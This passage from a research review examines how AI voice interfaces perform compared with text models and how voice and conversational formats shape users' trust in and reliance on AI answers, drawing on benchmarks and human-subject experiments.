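Lin and colleagues compare writing an answer to drafting, and speaking one to performing live. A text model can try one approach to a problem, detect a mistake and start again before the user sees anything. A model in a spoken conversation has to start talking almost at once, because several seconds of silence feel like a fault. It can't take back what it has said, so if it starts with a bad approach, the rest of the answer may follow that approach too.

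Giving a voice model more time to think doesn't always improve its answers. When Lin and colleagues switched on the "thinking" mode of a voice model called Audio Flamingo 3, the wait rose from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds and its average score fell from 1.7% to 1.5%. They take this as evidence that the problem goes deeper than a lack of time, but a model that gets nearly everything wrong is a poor test of what extra thinking can do. LiveAnswer is a better test. It solved 68 problems, which suggests that a voice system can do much better if a strong model does the reasoning.

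LiveAnswer still solved 18 fewer problems than GPT-5 did in text. Lin and colleagues attribute most of this loss to the second model, which sometimes contradicted the reasoning it was supposed to report. On questions that required repeating a passage exactly, LiveAnswer scored 0.2%.

How these systems fail also affects what users believe. GPT-realtime and Google's equivalent were less likely than the other systems to give no final answer, and more likely to give a complete, fluent answer that was wrong. Early Siri usually failed visibly, by mishearing a word or falling back on a web search, and users in Luger and Sellen's study took this as a sign that it couldn't handle the task. A fluent wrong answer gives no such sign, so people who use a modern voice mode may have fewer chances to correct expectations that are too high, even though the system is far more capable than early Siri.

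### How much do the models lose by listening?

A fairer test of speech gives one model the same words as audio and as text. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) did this with 354 conversations in ten languages. Models received the user's side of each conversation either as a recording or as an exact transcript that kept hesitations and changes of mind. In one conversation, a speaker asks for five sticks of butter, changes it to ten and then goes back to five. A reply passed only if it met every requirement set for that conversation, such as remembering an earlier detail or sticking to an instruction.

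The English recordings were of real people, and the other nine languages used synthetic speech.

| Model | Passed with transcript, ten languages | Passed with speech, ten languages | Change in English, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.9% | 60.2% | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0% | 54.4% | −2.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0% | 50.0% | −7.3 |
| Doubao Seed Lite | 48.4% | 42.4% | +0.8 |
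| Qwen3.5 Omni | 40.1% | 38.1% | +0.5 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 64.0% | 32.4% | −24.9 |

Meta's Muse-Spark performed best of the six models with transcripts and worst with speech. Someone who had typed to it for a month before switching to speech would have good reason to expect more than it could do by voice. With Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Omni, the same person would notice almost no difference. Much of Muse-Spark's trouble with speech came from the recordings of earlier parts of the conversation. Replacing those with the model's own transcripts helped more than replacing only the latest recording.

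Earlier and smaller models also generally did worse with speech than with text, and how much worse depended on the task. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) compared four models on matched spoken and written questions, and all four were less accurate with speech. For the model it examined most closely, most of the difference came from one type of logic puzzle about who is lying. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) found that the average gap between speech and text for one small model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, grew from 3.1% on ordinary benchmarks to 19.7% on ones that required more reasoning. That model is several generations older than Qwen3.8 Omni, and the same paper describes a new model of similar size with an average gap of 0.7% on the ordinary benchmarks.

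All of these tests measure listening. They don't require a model to answer within a second or two, so a model could do well on them and still do badly in a live conversation.

### Live conversations and real tasks

Some companies offer both a real-time version of a model and a slower one that also accepts speech. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) compared seven such pairs on questions about what a caller's voice conveyed beyond the words. The real-time versions were right about 10 percentage points less often on average, and 21 points less often for Google's Gemini 3.8. Only three of the seven differences were statistically significant, and not every pair came from the same generation of models, so the average is a rough guide.

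*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voice systems could complete 278 customer service tasks. In each, a simulated customer phoned with a request, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle or changing a flight, and the system had to follow the company's rules and make the right changes in its database. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed between 31% and 51% when the customer had an American accent and a quiet line, and between 26% and 38% with background noise, interruptions and a wider range of accents.

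GPT-5 could reason before replying here too. In the quiet conditions, the best voice system did nearly as well as a text model that didn't reason first, which is close to what the mathematics results suggested. But in the noisy conditions, all the voice systems did worse than even that model.

Accents hurt performance the most overall, though they barely affected Google's system. Luger and Sellen's users had also named misheard words as the most common reason for failure, and four of the five women said their assistant couldn't reliably recognise their voice. A system that mishears a customer's name may fail to find the account, even if it could have handled the request well. It still sounds as fluent to that customer as to one it understands, so its voice can give the callers it mishears a false impression of how well it works for them.

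xAI's system completed slightly more tasks than the other two, although it interrupted customers the most. OpenAI's responded fastest, after 0.9 seconds on average, and always responded to the customer. Three systems are too few to show much of a pattern, but anyone who judged these by how smoothly they conversed would probably not have picked the one that completed the most tasks.

Voice systems can also seem less capable than they are. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested them on requests full of hesitations and corrections, and Gemini Live 3.1 stayed silent in 22% of cases. In most of those cases it had still used the software it needed for the task, and in three it had done so perfectly, but a user would naturally have assumed that nothing had happened.

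The same benchmark included a system that turns speech into text, sends it to a text model and reads the reply aloud, a design that might be expected to keep the text model's ability. The system always replied, but it took 10.1 seconds to finish a task, against 4.3 for Gemini Live. When speakers corrected themselves partway through a request, it scored 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for GPT-Realtime.

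These benchmarks use different tasks, so their results can't show how quickly the gap is closing. They do show that it is smallest in following a conversation, which by late 2026 the best model could do about as well in speech as in writing. A fluent voice is a much less reliable guide to what a system can do when the problem takes several steps and the system replies at once, or when the line is noisy and the caller's accent is unfamiliar to the system.

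### Which model is talking?

Until July 2026, a person who switched from typing to talking in ChatGPT also switched to a weaker model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in April that the voice mode still used a GPT-4o-era model, with a self-reported knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Willison thought many people didn't realise this because they would expect that "the AI that you can talk to should be the smartest AI".

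That intuition is close to the effect Becker and colleagues describe, but it is one developer's impression of what other people believe. There doesn't seem to be a survey that asks users which model they think they are talking to. The best supporting evidence comes from May 2024, when OpenAI had just demonstrated a new voice mode for GPT-4o. People who saw the label "4o" in their app tried the voice button and assumed they were using the new mode, but they were using the old voice feature. Willison found this unsurprising, since "most people don't distinguish models from features".

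If users do assume that a product is equally capable in text and speech, their experience with text, rather than the human-like voice, may mislead them. For example, a student who types competition problems to GPT-5 and sees it solve about 75% of them would expect GPT-realtime to do as well on similar problems asked aloud, but it would solve only 6%. A robotic voice would have led to nearly the same overestimate, unless it made the student suspect that something had changed.

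Someone who had only used the voice mode would make the opposite error and underestimate AI in general. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who observed that the free voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" in Instagram clips while OpenAI's best paid coding model worked productively for an hour. People who watched those clips could easily make the same mistake, however natural the voice sounded.

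OpenAI replaced its old voice mode on July 8, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*, the new voice model handles ordinary conversation, passes questions that need a web search or deeper reasoning to a stronger model (GPT-5.5 at launch), and can keep talking while it waits for the result. Willison (2026), who had used it for some weeks before the launch, found it very impressive.

This should remove much of the gap that Lin and colleagues measured, because the voice no longer has to wait for the reasoning or do without it. Their test and *τ-Voice* both came before GPT-Live, so neither can confirm this. LiveAnswer divided the work in a similar way and did far better at mathematics than the other voice systems, but it lost accuracy when one model reported another's reasoning. GPT-Live adds another possible point of failure, because the voice model must first identify hard questions.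 If it misses one, the user gets a quick answer from the weaker model in the same voice that delivers the stronger model's answers.

The voice model also varies. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists GPT-Live-1 as the default for paying users and a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, for everyone else. Since September, other companies have been able to build GPT-Live-1 into their own products. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026) says it can pass deeper reasoning to whatever models and tools a developer connects to it. Someone who relies on ChatGPT's voice mode could therefore phone a shop and reach an assistant that converses just as easily but gets its answers from a much weaker model.

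## Spoken advice that turns out right or wrong

People who used Siri in its early years lowered their expectations after a few failures, but interviews could not show whether the voice had made them slower to do so. In an experiment, researchers can vary the voice and the quality of the advice separately. If a voice affects only first impressions, it should matter less as people find out how good the advice is. If it also affects how they interpret mistakes, they may keep following bad advice.

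### True and false clues

In *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, Westby, Radke and colleagues (2024) had 69 people work on a puzzle over video calls, in 20 teams of three or four. Each team had 40 minutes to figure out what the curses on a set of treasure chests meant. The "octopus curse", for example, applied only to chests in which no gems touched.

An "AI assistant" called the Puzzle Master joined each call as a voice and a black screen. It gave six recorded clues at fixed times and didn't respond to anything the teams said. Half the teams heard a voice actor and half heard a robotic synthetic voice. Within each half, five teams got true clues and five got false ones. For example, one true clue was that the octopus curse had to do with the separation between gems, and one false clue was that it had to do with their sizes.

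Afterwards, everyone rated the Puzzle Master on the Godspeed questionnaire and answered six questions about trust. The voice made no significant difference to perceived intelligence (*p* = .183), trustworthiness (*p* = .405) or how far the teams got. The quality of the clues made a large difference to both ratings. After 30 minutes, teams with true clues were also ahead by 1.4 of the seven milestones. By the end, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 and was no longer significant, because several misled teams made quick progress once they realised the clues were bad. Some noticed when they solved a step before the false clue for it arrived, and others after repeatedly failing to make the clues work.

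Westby and colleagues conclude that people judged the Puzzle Master on its merits rather than its voice. That may be right, but the results are far from ruling out an effect of voice.

The perceived-intelligence score is the sum of five answers, each from 1 to 5, so it ranges from 5 to 25. Among people who got false clues, the human voice scored 2.41 points higher than the robotic one, with a standard error of 1.81 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to +6. The data are therefore compatible with effects ranging from the human voice slightly lowering a bad adviser's rating to raising it by six points, nearly as much as the 6.52 points that true clues added to the robotic voice's rating. In Cowan and colleagues' listening test, a human recording scored 1.6 points higher than a robotic voice on a seven-point competence scale. That difference is equivalent to about 5.4 points on the 5-to-25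 scale, which is inside the interval.

When the clues were true, the estimate reversed, and people rated the human voice as slightly less intelligent than the robotic one. Westby and colleagues' model has an interaction term, which measures how much the effect of the voice changes when the clues are true. For perceived intelligence, this term was −4.05, and adding it to 2.41 gives −1.64. The table gives the same calculation for each rating.

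| Rating | Human voice minus robotic, false clues | Human voice minus robotic, true clues | True clues minus false, robotic voice | True clues minus false, human voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness (5–25) | +2.5 | −2.4 | +3.5 | −1.4 |
| Animacy (5–25) | +3.5 | −3.0 | +4.0 | −2.5 |
| Perceived intelligence (5–25) | +2.4 | −1.6 | +6.5 | +2.5 |
| Trustworthiness (6–30) | +1.9 | −1.3 | +15.6 | +12.4 |

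The average of the two voice differences for perceived intelligence is only 0.4 points, and the published standard errors imply an interval of roughly −2 to +3. This is reasonable evidence that a human voice doesn't add many points on average across good and bad advice, but weak evidence that it doesn't raise ratings of an adviser that gives bad advice, which is the case that matters for over-reliance. The *p*-value of .183 comes only from the teams that got false clues, and there were just ten of them.

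The interaction was significant for human-likeness and animacy but not for perceived intelligence, where its *p*-value works out to about .08. True clues raised the robotic voice's rating by 6.5 points but the human voice's by only 2.5. If that difference is real, the human voice made it harder to tell a good adviser from a bad one. A voice could have this effect without raising the average rating, so a study that compared only averages would miss it.

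Westby and colleagues suggest that people's expectations explain the human-likeness scores. The puzzle was hard, and only three teams finished it, so people may have expected a human-sounding assistant to struggle as they did and a robotic one to know things they didn't. An assistant that broke these expectations then seemed less human. The same expectations might make people more lenient about wrong clues from a human voice. But with five teams in each group, one or two unusual teams could have produced much of the pattern.

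This experiment is also hard to use as a test of human-like cues. Such cues are supposed to make a system seem more capable by making it seem more human, but the voice actor did not consistently seem more human than the synthetic voice, and she seemed less human when the clues were true.

The trust result is less informative than it looks because the six questions, on whether the clues were helpful and whether the Puzzle Master was misleading the team, nearly amounted to asking whether the clues were true. Westby and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few teams to detect a subtle effect on team performance. They also collected all their ratings at the end, so it is unclear whether the voice made a first impression that experience then corrected or never made one.

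### Wrong advice in Battleship

In *Influence of Robots' Voice Naturalness on Trust and Compliance*, Becker, Braach and colleagues (2025) had 68 people play Battleship, a game of guessing where an opponent's ships are hidden, with a robot assistant that repeatedly gave incorrect advice. Another 60 people had helped choose the robot's natural and mechanical voices. Players were more likely to rely on the robot when it had the natural voice, and they also perceived it as safer.

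Becker, Braach and colleagues conclude that natural voices "might not lead to over-reliance", although this result looks like it. They treated accepting the robot's advice as a sign of trust and response time as a sign of compliance. They report that the voice could affect compliance but had no direct effect on trust. Part of the effect may therefore be that people responded faster to the natural voice. The researchers also found the natural voice easier to understand. A player who isn't sure whether a flat voice said "B" or "D" will hesitate, whatever they think of the robot's skill.

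Following bad advice also does fairly little harm in Battleship. In the standard game, ships cover 17 of the 100 squares, so most guesses miss no matter who makes them. A player learns little about the robot from one miss and loses only a turn. In the treasure puzzle, a false clue could send a team in the wrong direction for several minutes.

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. When the clues were false, Westby and colleagues' estimate also favoured the human voice, though not significantly. The teams also measured different outcomes, since one asked for opinions and the other watched people play.

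In this kind of research, people's stated trust often doesn't match their behavior. *Emotional Musical Prosody for the Enhancement of Trust in Robotic Arm Communication* (2020) reports a study in which 46 people got suggestions from a simulated robot arm. People reported more trust when the arm responded with expressive musical phrases than with single notes or silence, but they agreed with its suggestions no more often. In her thesis, *The impact of voice on trust attributions*, Torre argues that what people say about trust does not predict how they behave. If she is right, the unchanged ratings in the treasure puzzle don't rule out over-reliance.

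### An assistant that gets everything right

The largest of these experiments was much better able to detect an effect of voice on ratings. In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) showed 785 people a three-minute video in which a woman planned a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, and had one of four male voices: a human recording, the same recording edited to sound robotic, a modern AI-generated voice or an older text-to-speech voice from Apple's Mac software. The words were the same in every version, and Otto always completed the task.

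Thirty-two of the 195 people who heard the edited recording complained, unprompted, that it was unclear, weird or unpleasant. The researchers therefore based their main conclusions on the other three voices, which 590 people heard.

The human and AI-generated voices both made Otto seem more human than the older synthetic one did. But the voice made no significant difference to perceived intelligence (*p* = .304) or trust, although one of the two trust measures came very close to significance (*p* = .051). With nearly 200 people per voice, the experiment would probably have detected a standardised difference of 0.3, less than half the size of the one between Iris and the unnamed car. Its results are therefore much better evidence of little or no effect than those of the treasure puzzle.

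This finding applies only to an assistant that visibly succeeds, though. Viewers never saw Otto make a mistake, such as booking the wrong flight. Trust was high with every voice, perhaps because viewers had just watched Otto do its job, so a better voice may have had little room to raise it. They also watched someone else use Otto, so they had nothing to lose by misjudging it.

When the researchers included the edited recording, the voice did affect perceived intelligence (*p* = .039). The difference was between that recording and the AI-generated voice. An unpleasant or unclear voice may make a system seem less intelligent even when it succeeds, while making a clear voice more human does little to make it seem more intelligent. The same effect could explain part of the gap in Cowan and colleagues' listening test.

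### Generous and mean partners

Experience can also change how people respond to a voice they initially trusted. In *Trust in artificial voices*, Torre, Goslin and colleagues (2018) tested this with an investment game. In each round, a player received some money and decided how much to invest with a partner. The researchers tripled the investment, and the partner returned part of the tripled amount. A "generous" partner always returned more than the player had invested, and a "mean" one always returned less. Each game lasted 20 rounds, which gave players many chances to learn which kind of partner they had.

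In the first two experiments, the partner was a computer that spoke with a recorded human voice before each investment. Players had £8 to invest each round. Earlier research had found that British listeners trust a standard southern English accent more than a Liverpool or Birmingham one. The table shows the average investment per round.

| Experiment | Accent | Generous partner | Mean partner |
|---|---|---|---|
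| First (44 people) | Standard southern English | £6.34 | £2.14 |
| First (44 people) | Liverpool | £5.30 | £3.06 |
| Second (108 people) | Standard southern English | £5.81 | £3.05 |
| Second (108 people) | Birmingham | £5.46 | £3.56 |

The partner's behaviour mattered most, but accent still made a difference over 20 rounds of clear feedback. People invested more with the southern accent when the partner was generous and less when it was mean. Torre and colleagues explain this as a "congruency effect", in which people reward a voice that behaves as they expected and punish one that disappoints them.

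People who heard the southern accent cut their investments more in response to meanness, and so lost less money. This is almost the opposite of over-relying on a good first impression. A similar reaction would protect people whose hopes had been raised by a voice assistant's human-like voice, because they would react strongly to its failures. Some of the disappointed Siri users seem to have reacted this way.

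The third experiment directly compared a natural voice with a synthetic one. A small humanoid robot played the game with 120 people, using either recordings of a woman or the same recordings flattened in pitch and filtered to sound synthetic. When the robot was generous, people invested somewhat more with the synthetic voice, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .068). When it was mean, they invested more with the natural voice, but only in the second half of the game.

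Congruency can explain this result only if people expected better behaviour from the synthetic voice at the start. That is possible, since some people expect machines to be impartial, but it doesn't fit the usual claim that human-sounding voices raise expectations. The result also resembles the pattern in the treasure puzzle, where the human voice did relatively better with bad advice and relatively worse with good advice. The Battleship result fits the first half of that pattern. All three results are small or borderline and concern different outcomes, so they may agree by chance. But they suggest that a natural voice might make people respond less to how well a machine behaves, which would be worth testing directly.

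The investment game measures whether people expect a partner to be fair, not whether they think it is competent. A mean partner can return the money but chooses not to. People could respond differently to a navigation system's wrong turn, because they may see it as a mistake rather than a betrayal.

### Trust as advice gets worse

Human-like cues might also make people slower to lose trust in a system that becomes less reliable. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) tested this in three experiments. People received advice from a computer, an animated avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less for the more human-like advisers, which the researchers call "trust resilience". This effect was stronger when people were more uncertain.

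Resilient trust is useful if the adviser's errors are temporary, but if the adviser keeps getting worse, it delays a correction that people ought to make. This is the clearest account of how a human-like cue could lead to over-reliance even after people have seen mistakes. But the advisers differed in both appearance and behaviour, so the result can't be attributed to voice. The differences in resilience also largely disappeared when the advisers used human-like behaviour to repair trust, so a plain computer could apparently gain much of the same resilience by responding to its errors as a person would.

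Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) tried to replicate the effect in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they guessed alone, received a recommendation, judged how much they trusted it and then made a final choice. The recommendations came from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer. The share of correct recommendations fell in stages from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and zero. The decline in trust differed between advisers, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

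One reason may be that every participant met all four advisers and saw each fail. After watching the first go from always right to always wrong, they had good reason to be suspicious of the next. The original result could also be specific to its task. Either way, the evidence for trust resilience now looks weaker than it did in 2016.

Other studies have found that people keep some trust in an adviser after it makes errors. Westby and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp (2019) in which people played three rounds of a puzzle game with an adviser whose advice was either good or mixed. People asked for more advice when it was good, whatever the adviser looked like. But even after experience with the advice, they still trusted a virtual character or a human more than a plain computer, both in what they said and in what they did.

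*Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (Krantz et al., 2022) compared trust in faulty and fault-free robots. Trust differed significantly between them when the robots were silent but not when they spoke (*p* = .179). Other researchers have suggested from this that speech protects a robot's reputation. But a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in another don't show that the effect of faults differed between them. The experiments compared speech with silence, so they can't show that a more human voice would offer more protection than a robotic one.

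A voice may also affect how readily people forgive a mistake without affecting how capable they think the system is. Rutsatz (2026) summarises five experiments in which a restaurant robot brought the wrong order. A human-like voice could convey social support after the mistake, while a more human-like appearance had no comparable effect. A customer who feels supported may be less annoyed without expecting the robot to get the next order right.

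### Why the results differ

Length of exposure explains less than one might expect. Voice had no detectable effect on perceived intelligence after people watched Otto for three minutes, while in the robot investment game, the natural voice's advantage with a mean partner appeared only in the second half. If first impressions simply faded with time, the effect would appear early and then weaken.

What people learn about a system seems to matter more than how long they are exposed to it. Cowan and colleagues' listeners and Otto's viewers both had only brief exposure, but Otto's viewers saw it plan a trip, which gave them good evidence of its performance. Westby and colleagues cite an experiment by Yin and others (2019) in which people saw a stated accuracy for a machine-learning model and then watched how often it was right. Both affected whether people accepted the model's suggestions, but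 a high stated accuracy did not make up for poor performance. A voice is a much vaguer claim than a stated accuracy, so evidence should override it more easily.

That evidence has to be clear. De Visser and colleagues found that trust was most resilient under uncertainty, and a miss in Battleship doesn't clearly show that the advice was bad. Clear feedback doesn't always remove the effect of a voice, though. Players in the investment game knew exactly how much money they got back, and accents still changed what they did next. Some uncertainty remained, because they had to guess whether the partner would behave the same way in the next round. Haresamudram and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Torre and others in which a "smiling" voice kept trust higher even when people had evidence that the agent did not deserve it.

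Small samples probably account for some of the disagreement. If half of the 68 Battleship players heard each voice, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.7 standard deviations. When an experiment that small finds an effect, the estimate is likely to be too large. The treasure puzzle provides even weaker evidence, because there were only 20 teams and team-mates influenced one another. Of these experiments, the one with Otto deserves the most weight on perceived intelligence, but Otto never gave bad advice, so the results don't show how people respond to it.

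Reviews that combine many studies don't settle the matter either. Westby and colleagues cite a 2011 review by Hancock and others in which a robot's attributes, including human-likeness, had almost no association with trust compared with its performance. Haresamudram and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Roesler and others, covering 78 studies and about 6,000 people, which found that human-like design raised trust by a medium amount. These findings could both be right if human-likeness raises trust when people have little else to go on, but matters much less when they can see a robot succeed or fail. Neither average measures how often people accept wrong answers.

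Hapsari and colleagues' procedure would be a good way to test this. Because people guessed before and after each recommendation, researchers could count how often a wrong recommendation changed a right answer. They would need to vary only the adviser's voice, and give each person only one voice so that one adviser's failures didn't affect trust in the next. They could also delay or withhold the correct answers for some people, to better match how people use voice assistants. A Battleship player sees a miss at once, but someone who asks an assistant how long to roast a chicken doesn't find out whether the answer was right until that evening, and someone who asks when a treaty was signed may never find out.

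## Language-model answers read aloud and written in the first person

Schroeder and Epley compared hearing people's words with reading them. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison with a machine's answers.

### Twenty answers with and without a voice

Cohn and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, recruited 2,165 American adults aged 18 to 90. Each participant clicked an "Ask" button to put 20 prewritten questions to what looked like a language model, but the answers were scripted. The questions covered medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Half of the participants only read the answers, while the other half also heard a female synthetic voice read them aloud. Within each half, some people saw answers that opened with "Here's what I found" and others saw "Here's what the system found".

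After each answer, people rated its accuracy and said how risky it would be to rely on it if it was wrong and whether they would check it against another source. At the end, they rated the system's trustworthiness and completed five items adapted from the Godspeed questionnaire, which added up to an anthropomorphism score out of 25.

| Measure | Adding the voice | Saying "I" instead of "the system" |
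|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each answer | Higher | No general effect; higher for medication, lower for careers |
| Risk if the answer was wrong | No significant effect | No general effect; lower for medication, higher for careers |
| Intention to check the answer | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Trustworthiness of the system | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Anthropomorphism score | Higher | No significant effect |

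Both effects of the voice were small. People who heard it scored 0.72 points higher out of 25 on anthropomorphism than those who didn't, equivalent to 72 in every 100 listeners raising one of their five answers by one step. The reported coefficient, 0.36, is half that gap because the analysis used sum coding. Cohen's *d* works out at about 0.17, roughly a quarter of the difference between Iris and the unnamed car.

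The published coefficients imply that a typical person who only read the answers would call about 33% of them "completely accurate", compared with about 38% for one who also heard them, a difference of roughly one answer in 20.

The risk question was unlikely to reveal an effect of voice because it covered how bad a mistake would be, not how likely one was. A wrong antibiotic dose is just as dangerous whether people read it or hear it.

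### A second analysis of the same people

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 1,485 adults from four generations. The researchers selected them from the 2024 sample, with similar numbers from each generation, so the second paper is not an independent replication of the first.

It does give separate results for the five Godspeed items, one of which ran from "incompetent" to "competent". People who heard the voice rated the system as slightly more competent and slightly more human-like, but not significantly more natural, conscious or lifelike. The odds of a higher competence rating were roughly 30% greater with the voice, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.14. This is the most direct evidence so far that a language model seems more capable when people hear its answers as well as read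 them. It is not very strong, because the effect was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for education, race, ethnicity and gender.

The new analysis also makes the accuracy result look less certain. In the 2024 paper, the standard error for the voice's effect on accuracy is about a tenth of those for risk and checking, which is implausibly small given that the same people rated the same answers. The 2026 analysis allowed for differences between individual questions and produced a voice effect of almost the same size, but with a much larger standard error. The effect was still significant, though not by a wide margin.

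Age made more difference than voice. On average, Generation Z (aged 18 to 26) scored the system 1.6 points lower for anthropomorphism than Baby Boomers (aged 58 to 77) did. The gap between voice and text was only 0.54 points in this smaller sample, and it was similar in every generation. Baby Boomers rated the system as more human-like than average but its answers as less accurate than average, so higher ratings for human-likeness don't always come with higher ratings for accuracy.

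### Were the answers right?

Cohn and colleagues write that all the information was accurate to the best of their knowledge, and their published list of answers mostly supports this. For example, the system correctly gave 165°F as the safe temperature for cooked chicken.

The list contains at least one mistake, though. One answer gave the height of Hyperion, the world's tallest tree, as 344 feet, but it is about 380 feet. Another answer described peanut oil as typically safe for people with a peanut allergy because it is highly refined, but left out the potentially important warning that cold-pressed peanut oil may not be safe.

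For nearly all the questions, then, "completely accurate" was a fair rating, and people who only read the answers gave it too seldom. The voice brought ratings slightly closer to the answers' actual accuracy and didn't cause an overestimate. But a voice that raised belief in right and wrong answers equally would have produced the same result, and the researchers didn't report ratings for the tree question separately.

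The experiment also can't show whether the voice led to over-reliance. People who heard it were no less likely to say they would check the answers, but any effect on checking may have been too small to detect. In the 2026 analysis, each step up in rated accuracy went with 30% lower odds of intending to check. The voice raised the average accuracy rating by less than a tenth of a step, which would lower those odds by about 3%, and an experiment with 2,165 people would probably miss a change that small. People were also saying what they would do about questions they hadn't chosen, which may differ from what they do when they want to know the answer.

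### "I found" and "the system found"

Chatbots commonly call themselves "I". In *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, Ball (2026) describes first-person, conversational writing as part of a general effort to make AI output seem human. But Cohn and colleagues cite Siri guidelines in which Apple told developers to avoid personal pronouns.

The system's use of "I" had no effect on how human-like or trustworthy it seemed. In the 2024 analysis, "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate. Both effects were tiny, and each changed a typical person's chance of rating an answer "completely accurate" by about two percentage points.

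The researchers speculate that saying "I" made the system sound like an expert on medicines but made its career advice sound like an opinion. These effects may not be real, because both results depend on the implausibly small standard errors in the 2024 paper, and neither reappeared in the 2026 analysis. The later analysis included fewer people, so it could have missed a real effect, but an effect small enough to miss would hardly matter to a user.

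This was a fairly weak test of first-person language. The pronoun appeared in an opening phrase that participants saw 20 times, and Cohn and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped noticing it. Everyday chatbots use "I" throughout a conversation, in phrases such as "I think" and "I'm fairly sure". Those phrases are harder to study as cues because they also indicate how certain an answer is.

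The few other tests don't provide strong evidence that the pronoun matters either. Wallbridge and colleagues found little benefit from first-person speech in a self-driving car. Cohn and colleagues describe an experiment by Seeger and Heinzl (2021) in which people trusted a customer-service chatbot more when it used words like "I" and "me". But that chatbot also paused before replying, while the other version replied at once, so the pause could have caused the difference.

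### Answers with errors in them

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in the United Kingdom, with 556 and 666 people. Everyone saw or heard short answers to general questions, such as how many people died when the Titanic sank. Half of the answers were accurate, and the rest contained two to four errors, some of which people could spot without knowing the subject. One answer advised anyone who meets a wolf to make loud noises so that the wolf won't notice them.

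Some participants read the answers as Wikipedia entries, some watched a recording of ChatGPT typing them, and some watched a video of an Alexa speaker saying them aloud. The wording was the same in all three formats. Participants then rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. In the larger experiment, removing the brand names for half of the participants made no difference to the results.

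People generally rated the accurate answers higher than the faulty ones. The table shows how the format affected the gap in ratings, a measure of how well people could tell the two apart.

| Comparison | 556 people | 666 people |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant and encyclopedia | Worse with the voice assistant (*p* < .001) | Worse with the voice assistant (*p* = .008) |
| Voice assistant and typing chatbot | Worse with the voice assistant (*p* = .02) | No significant difference (*p* = .665) |
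| Typing chatbot and encyclopedia | No significant difference (*p* = .212) | Worse with the chatbot (*p* = .029) |

Only the result comparing the voice assistant with the encyclopedia held in both experiments. It comes closer than anything in Cohn and colleagues' data to showing that a voice misleads people, because it concerns belief in false statements.

It is unclear whether the voice did this by seeming human. Listeners can't go back over a sentence, so they miss contradictions more easily, and that would be just as true with a robotic voice. People also found the spoken answers harder to follow than either kind of text. The voice did not seem especially human, either. When people in the smaller experiment rated how much they felt they were dealing with an intelligent being, Alexa averaged 3.41 out of 7, the text chatbot 3.72 and the encyclopedia 2.49. The order was the same in the larger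 experiment.

Anderl and colleagues think both that listening made errors harder to catch and that a conversational format made people less critical. The chatbot tests the effect of the conversational format better because people could reread its answers, but its results were inconsistent. Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, found that people rated text as similarly credible whatever interface it appeared in. Anderl and colleagues point out that the ChatGPT interface in that study was less obviously conversational.

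A newer experiment in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) supports the idea that the format matters. In it, 405 people in Poland rated the credibility of two true and two false health claims from 1 to 5. One of the false claims was that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Each person saw all four claims in one format: online articles, conversations with ChatGPT or posts on a discussion forum.

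| Format | True claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

The format did not significantly affect how credible people found the true claims, but they found the false ones more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an article. Averaged over all four claims, the credibility ratings for ChatGPT and the article did not differ significantly, which may help explain why Huschens and colleagues found no difference between interfaces.

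The false claims were most credible on the forum, where the apparent authors were people. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on a machine seeming human. But the formats also differed in other ways. For example, the article had a photograph, and the forum username suggested a health expert. Even with ChatGPT, the average rating for false claims was below the midpoint of 3, so the format made people less sceptical without convincing most of them. In the ChatGPT group, how often people used language models had almost no relation to their ratings.

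A conversation can also make people more critical. In an experiment in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people decided how likely they were to eat at a restaurant. When its inspection grade was missing, people who had heard a conversation were more likely to mention this, and reacted more negatively, than people who had seen a Yelp page. An error inside a fluent reply is harder to notice than a missing reply to a question, which may be why Anderl and colleagues' participants had more trouble.

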